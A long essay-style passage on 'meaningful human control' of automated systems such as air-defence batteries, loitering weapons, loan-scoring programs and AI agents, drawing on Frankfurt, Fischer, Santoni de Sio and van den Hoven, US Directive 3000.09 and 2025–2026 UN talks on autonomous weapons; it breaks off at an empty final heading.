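A supervisor needs information from a source other than the process that may have gone wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a 2016 crash that killed a driver whose car was in autonomous mode, after the system misclassified a large white truck as a piece of the sky. A driver can at least look through the windscreen, but a remote supervisor who saw only the computer's labels would have been shown clear sky. She would have been unable to catch this kind of mistake even with years of training and a stop button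 that worked perfectly.

Time is the easiest condition to state exactly. Let *W* be the interval between the first sign of a mistake that the supervisor could detect and the last moment at which stopping the machine would still prevent the harm. She is in time only if

*notice + understand + decide + act + machine's response ≤ W*

Suppose that an operator needs three seconds to notice an odd track, six to check it, two to decide and one to press the button, and that the launcher takes another second to respond, for a total of thirteen seconds. If *W*, the time available for an intervention to take effect, is ten seconds, she can't use her veto in time, even though each step is quick. For the bank's letter, *W* might be several hours, because an officer can pull the letter until it goes out at night. An AI agent's user has a longer *W* when the agent deletes a file that he can restore than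 when it sends an email.

Hobbs and Li advise putting a person on the loop when approving each step would take too long, but someone who is too slow to approve an action may also be too slow to stop it. Supervision helps with the speed problem only if most actions need no attention and there is early warning of the bad ones. The Prindle Institute, a university ethics centre, similarly argues that accidents with self-driving cars often happen quickly and that intervening can make things worse. A supervisor therefore also needs to know when not to intervene.

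Authority and willingness are harder to inspect than a screen or a button. A driver whose employer has forbidden him to brake still has a working brake pedal, but the more obedient he is, the less likely he is to use it. Willingness is even harder to inspect than authority, because a supervisor who would never overrule the machine and one who has had no reason to can both go a year without intervening. The bank could learn more by adding a few clearly mistaken refusals to the evening's letters and checking whether the officer withdraws them.

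All six conditions must hold at the same moment and for the same mistake, so a supervisor may be ready for some mistakes but not others. The coasting driver can avoid a parked van that he sees from a hundred metres away, but not a deer that jumps out in front of him. Calling a system "supervised" is misleading without specifying which of its mistakes the supervisor could catch. The argument from the coasting driver also assumes that some real supervisors stay ready through long quiet periods, which is a question for experiments.

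### The driving instructor

A different car example, from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, is a problem for the argument even when the supervisor meets all six conditions. Fischer and Ravizza use the term "guidance control" for the kind of control that makes people morally responsible. An agent has it when her action comes from her own reasons-responsive mechanism, which is roughly the way she actually made up her mind.

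An agent has guidance control only if the mechanism that produces her action responds to reasons. Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, tests for this by keeping the mechanism fixed and changing the reasons. There must be some possible situation in which the agent has a reason to do otherwise and acts on it, and she must recognise reasons in a minimally coherent pattern. She doesn't have to act on every good reason, so weak-willed people can pass. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven later used guidance control to build a theory of design.

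Fischer's "guidance control" differs from Frankfurt's "guidance", despite the similar name. Guidance control depends on how the movement actually came about, whereas Frankfurt's driver guides the car because of what he could do if something went wrong. Fischer calls the power to guide the car in a different way "regulative control".

In an ordinary right turn, a driver has both guidance control and regulative control. Fischer then imagines a hidden steering fault that would make the car go right even if the driver tried to turn it elsewhere. If she turns right as usual, she has guidance control without regulative control, because she steered the car but could not have made it go anywhere else. Fischer adds that an instructor with dual controls could take the place of the fault. The instructor would force the car right if the learner showed any inclination to go another way, but he does nothing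 because she turns right by herself.

Fischer argues that the learner guides the car even though she had no alternative. The instructor is also a supervisor on standby, alert and qualified, with working controls and the authority to use them. By Fischer's definition, the learner still has guidance control, because the turn came from her reasoning and not his. The instructor's readiness to intervene did not make the turn his own action, just as it did not make him the driver for the rest of the lesson.

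The battery's operator looks more like the driving instructor than like Frankfurt's driver, whose car is pulled downhill by gravity whatever is on the road. The battery's computer plays the learner's role, because it sorts the incoming objects and picks which ones to fire at. Premise 3 treats the computer as one more thing that keeps a process going, as gravity does. The instructor's car suggests that this leaves out the most important fact about the computer, which is that it picks the targets.

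Frankfurt's own account gives this objection some support. He distinguished purposive movements that a person guides from those that some other mechanism guides. A person's pupils widen in dim light, which helps her see, but she doesn't guide them. An interceptor that corrects its course towards a target also moves purposively, and the supervisor's presence doesn't by itself show that she guides the corrections.

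Hobbs and Li describe a system that reverses the usual roles by having a machine supervise a human. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014, monitors the pilot's flying. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Its designers made it wait until after a human pilot would have acted. Hobbs and Li credit it with saving thirteen pilots. On a flight where it never activates, the system is ready throughout and limits what can go wrong, but the pilot chooses where to go, and nobody would say that the system flew the aircraft.

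The step from the coasting driver to the instructor is gradual. Cruise control adjusts the engine on a hill, but it holds a speed that the driver chose. A self-driving program may also choose when to overtake. As the machine decides more of what to do, its supervisor has less claim to have guided the particular action, and her control depends more on her power to prevent it.

A further problem arises if the computer can't have guidance control because it isn't an agent. The launch then came from the computer's process, which can't be responsible for it, and not from the operator. Unless she or somebody else has another kind of control over the launch, nobody can fairly be held responsible for the result, which would be a responsibility gap.

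### Shared control and responsibility for letting things happen

One reply is that more than one party can have control. In another of Frankfurt's examples, a man named Black wants Jones to kill Smith, and will manipulate Jones's brain if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones kills Smith for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. In *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, Di Nucci suggests that, if guidance is what matters, Black still takes part, because he can intervene, correct or inhibit what Jones does. Elsewhere Di Nucci considers a superhero who could easily have saved a woman named Jen from a killer named Ian. He thinks the superhero and Ian may both have had guidance, so her killing can belong to both of them.

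This does not relieve Jones of responsibility. Fischer (2012), in *The Irrelevance of Counterfactual Intervention*, argues that Black's unused device is irrelevant to whether Jones is responsible at all, because it does not help to explain what Jones did. This argument concerns only the person who acted, so it is compatible with the learner having guided the turn while the instructor also had some control over it.

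But sharing can spread control too widely. If the power to intervene is enough for a share of control, then the superhero shares control over every killing he could have prevented, and a general who could have telephoned the battery shares control over each launch. A supporter of standing readiness can limit this by appealing to the supervisor's job. The supervisor's commander assigned her to this machine and told her to watch for its mistakes, so her decision not to stop it is part of how the system is meant to work.

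Unlike Black, the supervisor also stands by to prevent a bad result, so her failure to act can determine whether a launch happens. Black stands by to ensure that the killing happens, and Fischer's instructor stands by to ensure that the car turns right. Neither would have changed the result by stepping in as planned.

That supports another reply, that people are responsible for what they knowingly let happen. In Fischer's example, John sees a child struggling in the sea, believes he could save the child with very little effort and walks on because he can't be bothered. If he was right, he is responsible for failing to save the child. But if sharks he didn't know about would have eaten him before he reached the child, he is responsible for not trying, though not for failing to save the child.

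Fischer explains the difference by extending guidance control to omissions. Someone who could have swum out and saved the child, but chose not to, controlled that failure. Similarly, an instructor who sees the learner heading for a cyclist and has time to brake, but lets her continue, controls the failure to brake even though she is steering. An operator whose stop button is disconnected is like John, who could not have saved the child because of the sharks. She may deserve blame for not pressing the button, but she did not control whether the interceptor launched.

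The reply works less well when the supervisor notices nothing. Fischer discusses Randolph Clarke's example of Sam, who promises to babysit and forgets. Clarke holds Sam responsible for not turning up because he is responsible for forgetting. An operator who reads a novel on duty may likewise be responsible if the battery shoots down an airliner that she never saw on her screen. But it would be odd to say that she was controlling the battery while she read, since she is to blame because she failed to control it.

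So responsibility can't serve as the test of control. Frankfurt argues that John would be responsible for leaving the child if he walked on for his own reasons, even if an irresistible desire would have stopped him from considering a rescue. A supervisor in that position would be to blame for not intervening, even though she could not have intervened. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn, however, that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Naming a supervisor as the responsible person without giving her these would be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

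Together the replies repair the argument by changing its conclusion. A ready supervisor has real control over whether the machine's actions go ahead, and she shares responsibility for the ones she lets through, but she has not made each action her own the way the coasting driver has. If people want human control to prevent mistakes, this may be enough. But Asaro wants a person to determine that each use of force is legitimate, and a supervisor does not do that merely by being able to stop an attack.

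### The battery in veto mode

The air-defence battery operator's control in automatic mode depends on what mistake the computer makes. Suppose a friendly transport plane strays from its route and the battery's computer classes it as a missile, even though the plane's transponder is still broadcasting its identity. If the operator's screen shows the transponder signal separately from the computer's classification, and she has twenty seconds and a working stop command, she can save the crew. If she sees the signal and does nothing, she has let the launch happen in the same sense that the instructor let the learner hit the cyclist.

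Now suppose the transponder has failed and she sees only the symbol the computer chose, which shows a plane as a missile. She is alert and her button works, but she has no reason to press it, so she does not control the battery with respect to this mistake. A second radar or a telephone line to air traffic control would help her more than another hour of training with the button.

One safeguard is for the machine to alert the operator when it needs human input. Under the US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, as Firlej and Taeihagh describe it, a weapon that can't complete an engagement consistently with its operators' intentions should seek further human input or terminate the engagement. That would help with tracks the computer marks as uncertain and free the operator from watching the clear ones, but it wouldn't help when the computer misidentifies a plane as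 a missile with high confidence.

An operator is likely to be especially reluctant to intervene here, because each veto might let a real missile through. She may reasonably decide to stop a launch only when she is nearly sure that the computer is wrong. That rule would rarely kill anyone over an empty stretch of sea, but under a busy air route it would let the system fire at a doubtful track that could be an airliner. She may also not have enough time to become nearly sure.

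## The case for control through design and command

The air-defence battery's operator may be able to catch a misidentified plane only if the battery has a second radar, and somebody decided whether to install one long before her shift began. People who place control in design and command think many of the most important choices are made in advance like this. They believe a system can be under meaningful human control with nobody at the console, if people made those choices well and can answer for them.

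### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control, which was mainly about a reasons-responsive mechanism inside one person, and extend the mechanism to include machines. On their view, when a commander attacks with an automated weapon, the mechanism behind the attack includes her reasoning, the sensors, the software and the screen, and control depends on whether these together respond to reasons.

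This suggests an answer to the problem of the driving instructor, where the turn was not the instructor's own action because the learner is a separate agent. The battery's computer also picks its own targets, but the interceptions can still be the actions of its designers and commanders if its sorting is part of how they act on their reasons.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call their version of reasons-responsiveness "tracking", after the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. An officer who would report an empty target area whatever the camera showed does not know that the area is empty, even on days when she is right. An automated system has to track in two ways:

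- If the facts were different in a way that matters morally, for example if there were children at the target, the system would register the difference.
- If the relevant people's reasons were different, the system would behave differently.

They illustrate a failure of tracking with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It classified new pictures correctly, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Nobody could have found the fault by counting correct answers on similar pictures. In the same way, a battery may have a spotless record only because no plane with a broken transponder has ever flown past it.

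A system that works with probabilities can meet the condition without being perfectly reliable, but people have to decide how much reliability is enough for its purpose. Designers can also change the surroundings instead of the machine. For example, a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it runs only in lanes that cyclists can't enter.

Tracking also doesn't require good aims. A commander might know that a weapon can't comply with the law of war and use it in an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the weapon as under meaningful human control because it responds to her reasons, even though those reasons are bad. They think control is necessary for a system to be morally acceptable, but not sufficient.

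### Tracing

Fischer and Ravizza also required that the mechanism be the agent's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this requirement into tracing. Drunk driving illustrates the idea. A driver may be too drunk to control her car when it crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink knowing that she would drive. With an automated system, the earlier choice may belong to someone other than the person at the controls.

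Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly blame her for those effects.

Airliners carry systems that steer them away from a collision, and pilots normally defer to these systems in a split-second emergency. Van den Hoven argues that a pilot has a duty to check beforehand whether the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do, or to have somebody check for him. If he skips the check and later finds that he can't prevent a collision, he is responsible because of that omission. If he did what he could and the designers had misunderstood their own system, the designers are responsible. Designers therefore owe pilots a system that a pilot can reasonably check.

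On this account, an operator at the button is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. She is not necessary because the system may respond to the reasons of a commander, a designer or a legislator, and the person who understands it and answers for it may be anyone involved in its design or use. She is not sufficient because she could approve every interception without providing either tracking or tracing. This would happen if the computer mistook transport planes for missiles, her screen showed the same error, and nobody had taught her how the computer fails.

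In practice, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven were closer to Asaro than this suggests. They thought that the robots of 2018 could not adjust to a changing battlefield, where a machine would have to recognize civilians who only appear to be taking part in armed resistance. In their view, a weapon that started attacks there without supervision would not be under meaningful human control. That judgment might not hold for better machines, but Asaro's objection would still apply.

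### Two designs for the bank's program

In one design, the bank trains its program on ten years of old loans. The program learns that people whose income fell by a third often defaulted, mostly because they had lost their jobs. Its answers are usually right. But it responds to the fall in income, not its cause, much as the other program responded to the snow, so it refuses the woman who is back from parental leave. It would have treated her the same way if she had lost her job. The bank refuses people because they can't repay, and the program does not track that reason.

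This design fails at tracing too. The developers know the program can't tell parental leave from redundancy, but they assume the lending department handles those cases. The head of lending knows she is responsible for refusals, but she believes the program already allows for leave. Each has half of what tracing requires. The bank could add an officer who confirms every refusal based on the score, but she would know less than either the developers or the head of lending.

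In a better design, the bank first writes down its reasons for refusing loans. It refuses people who can't afford the loan, and it doesn't count parental leave against anyone. Testers then make several hundred pairs of application files that differ in a single respect, such as whether income fell because of redundancy or leave. The program has to change its answer when the difference matters, and only then. If a file doesn't explain a fall in income, the program requests a recent payslip, and if that doesn't resolve the question, it sends the file to an officer. The head of lending studies the results, including the mistakes the program still makes. She signs off on its use, can suspend it, and knows she will be held responsible for bad refusals.

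The woman sends a payslip and gets her loan without any employee reading her file. The program has responded to the bank's reasons, and the decision can be traced to someone who understands how the program works. So this design passes, but only for the kinds of case that somebody thought to test. Another applicant's income may seem to have fallen because a payroll failure delayed his wages by two months. If the program classifies this as redundancy with high confidence, it won't request a payslip, and the head of lending won't hear about the error unless the applicant complains.

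### Military targeting

Merel Ekelhof, who has studied how armed forces choose targets, argues in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that control over an attack is already spread across many people and stages. NATO divides targeting into six phases. For a submarine's missile attack on a radar station, they would go roughly like this:

1. Political leaders and the commander set the aims of the campaign and the limits on force.
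2. Analysts find the radar station, collect evidence about its use and check that it is a lawful target.
3. Planners match a weapon to the target and estimate the harm to civilians nearby.
4. The commander approves the attack and assigns it to a unit.
5. The submarine's crew plans the mission and fires the missile.
6. Analysts assess the damage and advise on whether to attack again.

The US Air Force's six steps, which Asaro relies on, describe work done in the fifth phase. If only the crew's judgment counted, this attack would look badly controlled, because the crew may know little about the station beyond its coordinates and what others have told them. Ekelhof draws attention to the analysts, lawyers, planners and commander whose work the crew relies on.

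Her account is persuasive about who exercises control, but less persuasive about what they have to judge. Several people considered this radar station before the missile flew. But the same staff could go through the same six phases for the weapon that circles above a road, without anyone considering the truck it hits. So the targeting process shows that the person who fires doesn't have to be the one who judges the target, but it doesn't show that this judgment is unnecessary.

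Mark Roorda, another writer on targeting, took that further step. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report his argument, a commander who follows NATO's procedures will use an autonomous weapon only where it behaves as she intends, and if she uses it elsewhere, the blame is clearly hers. Both writers agree with him that control doesn't require a person close to the attack in space or time, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on how much a general would need to assess before using such a weapon. She would have to consider, among other things, its range and explosive power, whether it could comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, whether her staff could switch it off at once, and how well its operators are trained. A general ordered to assess all this may still be unable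 to do so.

### Delegation

Di Nucci gives a more general reason to think that people can keep control after they stop doing a task themselves. In *The Control Paradox* (2020), he observes that people often introduce technology to gain control and then fear that they have lost it to the technology. The paradox depends on equating control over a task with control over its outcome. A driver with anti-lock brakes no longer controls how hard the brakes grip from moment to moment, but she has more control over where the car goes because she can still steer while braking hard.

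The bank's head of lending might make the same case. She can forbid her forty loan officers to count parental leave against applicants, but each officer reads files in his own way, and she can't easily tell whether they obey. If a well-tested program reads the files instead, it applies her policy to every one, which gives her more control over who gets a loan.

The gain depends on her finding out when the program is wrong. Forty officers make different mistakes, and some of them will notice that the woman's salary has recovered, whereas a faulty program makes the same mistake about everyone in her position until somebody corrects it. Controlling a policy's results across thousands of applicants is also different from controlling what happens to one of them. Di Nucci's argument works well for the policy, but a lower rate of mistaken refusals will not satisfy someone who thinks the woman is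 owed a judgment about her own case.

### The American policy

The United States has written a version of this view into military policy, mainly in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, usually called Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, when he was deputy secretary of defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

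The directive relies heavily on work done before a weapon is used. Developers must test it under realistic conditions, and operators must have training and an interface they can understand. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some weapons from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases against missiles, so the air-defence battery with an operator at its console could be exempt.

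At the UN weapons talks in 2018, American diplomats explained why they used the word "judgment" instead of "control". They argued that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon but exercise little or no judgment if he approved its recommended strikes by reflex. For them, the important question was whether the machine helped carry out the intentions of its commanders and operators, which is close to what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean by "tracking".

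The point about reflexive approval is correct, but it does little to weaken the case for requiring a human judgment on each decision. Asaro makes the same complaint and would give the operator more time and information, whereas the American policy allows people to exercise the judgment earlier. The choice between these remedies depends on whether people judging earlier can take account of what an operator would have found later.

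The American diplomats also said that no single level of judgment suits every weapon or situation. Officials can therefore treat a battery that fires at missiles differently from a drone that fires at people, but the policy sets no clear minimum level of judgment. Outsiders have had little chance to see how officials apply the word "appropriate", because the Pentagon has disclosed little about its use of the review process, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

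President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and required a review every year afterwards. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, and the last known update is from January 2023.

The order gives some idea of what a new version might contain. It calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and for consistency with a policy of faster adoption. The instruction to revise the directive does not mention human judgment. Elsewhere, the memorandum requires AI systems to be "steerable", meaning that people can shape their internal behaviour towards set objectives, and "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take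 corrective action. Steerability is a form of design-level control. Controllability resembles standing readiness but is weaker, because the corrective action can come after the system has killed someone. Neither requires anyone to judge an attack beforehand.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a revision that sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. The question about testing matters most to defenders of design-level control. A weapon that kept its operator but had half the testing would look as closely supervised as before, but people would know less about what it might do.

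The US military also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. A new chapter on the future describes a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The two statements are compatible if the chapter describes a possible future and the official was describing the present. But if human control depends on the targeting process, it matters how much of that process people will still carry out.

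Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, an earlier part of that process. This fits Ekelhof's account well, because if a program draws up the target list, a rule that covers only the weapon applies too late to govern the choice of targets.

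### When reasons do not settle the matter

Tracking presupposes that people's reasons settle what the system should do, and Kozlovski (2025) argues that they may not. The battery might have one interceptor left when two missiles are coming in. One missile would hit a barracks with twelve soldiers inside, and the other would destroy a radar that warns a nearby town of air raids. The commander would have good reasons to protect both, and there may be no fact about which reasons are stronger. The computer would still fire at one of the missiles. Either choice would fit her reasons, but those reasons wouldn't explain why it protected one target and not the other.

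Asaro's argument about proportionality makes the difficulty worse. If people partly set the values while making a judgment, the computer has nothing to track until someone has made it.

Defenders can answer by tracing responsibility back to the designers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven remark that a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin must accept that others will hold her responsible for the result, since she chose to rely on the coin. Designers who know that such conflicts will arise can likewise have the system follow a fixed priority, pick at random or ask the operator, and then answer for that choice. The result might be no worse than a decision a commander had to make in four seconds.

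That answer works for conflicts that somebody foresaw. A program that turns soldiers' lives and radar coverage into a single score may give one missile 0.61 and the other 0.60, and fire at the one with the higher score. Nobody has decided how to treat the hard choice, because nobody noticed it. Designers would have to look for such conflicts before deployment and make the program flag them.

### Whose reasons count

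In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022), Herman Veluwenkamp asks whose reasons a system has to respond to. The definition of tracking requires the reasons to be human but doesn't specify whose. At the bank, the shareholders want profit, the regulator wants fair treatment and the applicant wants a loan. A program that pushes costly loans on people who can barely repay them might respond perfectly to the shareholders' reasons.

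Almost any system that works as somebody wants meets the tracking condition if anyone's reasons count. But if only good reasons count, the commander who knowingly used an unlawful weapon was not in control of it, although Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that she was.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven respond by letting the setting determine whose reasons are relevant. A self-driving car should follow traffic rules as the public authority sets them, not a driver's private interpretation. For the bank, lending law would rule out some of the shareholders' wishes. This works where a recognised institution has settled whose reasons are relevant. Otherwise, they accept that people who agree on tracking may still disagree about whether a particular system does it.

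A 2026 dispute shows how serious that disagreement can be. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, an AI company. The company had rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In its June memorandum, the White House then told agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's approval. If only the chain of command's reasons count, a model is out of control when its maker's safeguards keep it from carrying out a lawful order, but if the maker's reasons count too, those safeguards are part of human control. Tracking can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about who should be in charge.

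### Many hands

Spreading control over many people may leave nobody in charge. If a missile hits a school, the analyst can say she relied on the imagery, the planner on the analyst, and the crew on the commander, and each may have done their job competently.

Tracing is stricter than Ekelhof's account because it requires the same person to understand the weapon and accept responsibility for it. Understanding elsewhere in the organisation is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. They count this weapon as outside meaningful human control because no individual meets both demands. An army could therefore go through all six phases of targeting and still not meet the tracing condition.

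An army can reply that it has a remedy most organisations lack, because a commander already answers for what her subordinates do. The army could forbid her to use a weapon until its developers have shown her how it fails, and make her sign for its use in a particular place. She would need to know when not to rely on the weapon, but not how its software works, just as a pilot can use a collision-avoidance system without being able to build one. Somebody would also have to keep telling her what went wrong after the weapon entered service.

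Recent evidence on that last requirement is discouraging but limited. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed ten officials, each involved in a different military AI project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, although a 2021 Pentagon memo encourages such monitoring. Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the memo's principles. The office that helps teach those principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

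The Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, not all of them weapons. The survey covered ten, some at an early stage, so it can't show how common the problem is. An official might not know about monitoring because nobody has planned the deployment yet. But if officials still don't know about it when a weapon reaches its commander, she will be signing for a system whose later failures she may never hear about.

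## Can one judgment cover many actions?

When a commander authorizes a weapon to circle above a road for six hours, she makes one decision, and the weapon may then destroy a dozen trucks. Asaro would say that she has left a dozen decisions to the machine. A defender of design-level control could answer that she made one decision with a dozen results, as commanders have always done. The two might agree about what happened and disagree only about how many decisions there were.

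### What counts as one attack

The law of war supports Article 36's concession that one attack may include several target objects. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary and sets no maximum number of shots, targets or hours. Gunners who fire two hundred shells at an ammunition depot are usually making one attack, as are pilots who bomb the six hangars of an airfield. Nobody expects the pilots' commander to approve each bomb. Someone can therefore demand human control over every attack without demanding human approval of every target.

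It is hard to say how much a single attack can include. If hitting six hangars can count as one attack, the commander might also describe six hours above a road as one attack, or a week above a province. Requiring control over individual attacks would then demand very little of her.

The Protocol restricts this in places. Article 51 forbids a bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective, so an air force can't bomb a whole town because it has a barracks at one end and a fuel store at the other. That rule applies only where civilians are concentrated, so it might not help on an empty road. Article 57's duty to verify targets applies more widely. It covers the "objectives" of an attack, in the plural, so a commander who merges ten targets into one attack still has to do what is feasible to check all ten.

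States have kept more freedom in weighing civilian harm against military advantage. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that military advantage means the advantage expected from the attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. Several other states made similar declarations. The commander of the raid on the airfield may therefore weigh the expected civilian deaths against the value of closing the whole airfield. One judgment about proportionality can cover all six hangars, but she still has to check that each building is a hangar.

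### Lists, groups and categories

Suppose a commander wants to destroy twelve enemy trucks. She might study footage of all twelve and approve a list. She might see them driving in a column and order a weapon to attack the column. Or she might order the weapon to attack any military truck that uses the road before dark.

A commander can authorize attacks on many trucks with one signature, but what she has considered depends on the order. If she approves a list of trucks, she has considered each one. If she orders an attack on a column, she has considered the trucks as a group, and she knows roughly where they are and who is near them. If her order covers any military truck, she hasn't considered any particular truck, because she doesn't know which ones will come.

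UN negotiators drew a similar line in September 2026, when they were deciding which weapons their text would cover. According to a UN transcript, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, said that a "specific group of targets" must be a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they have named only a class of targets and the weapon identifies which objects belong to it, the weapon still counts as autonomous. He implied that a weapon sent against a formation that people had picked out might not count as autonomous.

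This is a sensible line, but a formation can change. The column might stop in a village, where a grain lorry parks behind the last truck. The commander judged the column without the lorry, so her judgment doesn't cover what the weapon would now destroy. A judgment about a group lasts longer than a judgment about a category, but it can still go out of date.

The user of an AI agent faces the same choice. If he opens the twelve invoices in a folder and tells the agent to send them, he has judged all twelve emails at once. Telling it to send an invoice whenever a job is finished means he has judged that kind of email in general, but not each one the agent sends.

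### A weapon above a road

People who let a commander authorise a category of targets usually want operating limits on what the weapon does next. Some imaginary numbers show how much these limits can achieve, and what they cost. Take the weapon above the road, and assume that:

- two objects an hour match its target profile, so it meets twelve in six hours
- it strikes every object that matches
- 3% of the matching objects are civilian, such as an army-surplus truck that a farmer has bought
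- whether one object is civilian has no bearing on whether the next one is.

Here, a wrongful strike is any strike on a civilian object, whether or not a court would find it unlawful. The weapon makes 12 × 0.03 = 0.36 wrongful strikes per mission on average. The chance that all twelve objects are military is 0.97¹², or about 69%, so the chance of at least one wrongful strike is about 31%.

The commander could limit the mission to one hour. The weapon would then meet two objects, and the chance of a wrongful strike would be 1 − 0.97², or about 6%. Or she could keep the six hours and have a person look at a video of each object before the weapon strikes. Assume this reviewer catches 80% of the civilian objects, never rejects a military one and always answers in time. The chance that any one object leads to a wrongful strike falls from 3% to 0.6%, and the chance of at least one wrongful strike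 during the mission falls to about 7%.

| Arrangement | Military objects struck, on average | Wrongful strikes, on average | Chance of at least one wrongful strike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six hours, no review | 11.6 | 0.36 | 31% |
| One hour, no review | 1.9 | 0.06 | 6% |
| Six hours, with review | 11.6 | 0.07 | 7% |
| One hour, with review | 1.9 | 0.01 | 1% |

The time limit and the reviewer protect civilians on the road that day about equally well. But the time limit is much worse for the army, because the weapon destroys only one-sixth of the military trucks it otherwise would have. The remaining trucks may deliver ammunition to the front, or the army may attack them with another weapon that makes its own mistakes.

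The time limit also doesn't make the weapon more accurate. The weapon still hits about three civilian objects for every 97 military ones, and harms fewer civilians only because it strikes less often. If the army needs all the trucks and flies six one-hour missions, the chance of a wrongful strike returns to just over 30%, unless somebody learns something between missions. The reviewer does reduce the error rate, to about six civilian objects for every thousand military ones.

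A time limit that leaves the weapon one-sixth of its targets prevents five-sixths of the expected mistakes, so a reviewer has to catch about 83% of mistakes to do as well. A reviewer who catches only 20% leaves a 25% chance of a wrongful strike and protects civilians less well than the time limit would.

Assuming that a constant 3% of matching objects are civilian understates the benefit of a time limit, because the commander knows most about the road when she launches the weapon. Suppose instead that the share is only 0.5% in the first hour, because she has just watched the road, and rises by one percentage point each hour, to 5.5% in the sixth. The average is still 3%, and six hours still produce an average of 0.36 wrongful strikes. But a one-hour limit now reduces the chance of a wrongful strike to 1%. This illustrates the argument from context, because the risk is lower when the weapon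 operates only while her information is fresh.

Mistakes may also come in clusters. A relief agency might drive army-surplus trucks in convoys of four. If all the civilian matches came in such convoys, an average of 0.36 matches per mission would mean a convoy on about one mission in eleven. The chance of any wrongful strike would fall to about 9%, but when a convoy did appear, the weapon would destroy four relief trucks. If it had to stop after two strikes and wait for a person to renew its authority, somebody would have a chance to notice the mistake before it destroyed the other two.

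Limits on place and target type can improve accuracy as well as reduce the number of strikes. The commander could choose a road that civilians don't use, or restrict the weapon to attacking tanks, which civilians rarely own.

She also needs some idea of the error rate to judge the mission sensibly. If one matching object in eight were civilian, the chance of a wrongful strike in six hours would be about 80%. Even with a correct error rate, the risk depends on how many missions a person authorises. The commander who authorises one mission accepts a risk of about 30%, while a general who orders ten like it accepts a 97% chance that the weapon will hit something civilian at least once. Someone should consider that combined risk, whether the general has made one decision or ten.

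### The question the chair asked

The UN negotiators took up this question in 2025. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists in den Bosch's questions for a consultation on human control. He asked whether the law of war always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether people could sometimes exercise control more indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target. He also asked what circumstances should determine how much control people need, and when.

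By 18 December 2025, the experts had provisionally agreed on an answer. Their draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. It lists five measures that states should take:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations, especially in view of the effects of letting the weapon identify, select and engage targets, and in which people give due regard to ethics
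- make sure that the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- prevent the weapon from making significant changes to its mission without human intervention
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself
- confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

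This list consists mainly of operating limits and ways to enforce them. It doesn't require a person to approve each target, and it doesn't clearly require a supervisor either, because a weapon that destroys itself after an hour could satisfy the measure on deactivation even if nobody could recall it. A human must assess the legal obligations, but the draft doesn't rule out a single assessment for the whole mission.

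### The last week of talks

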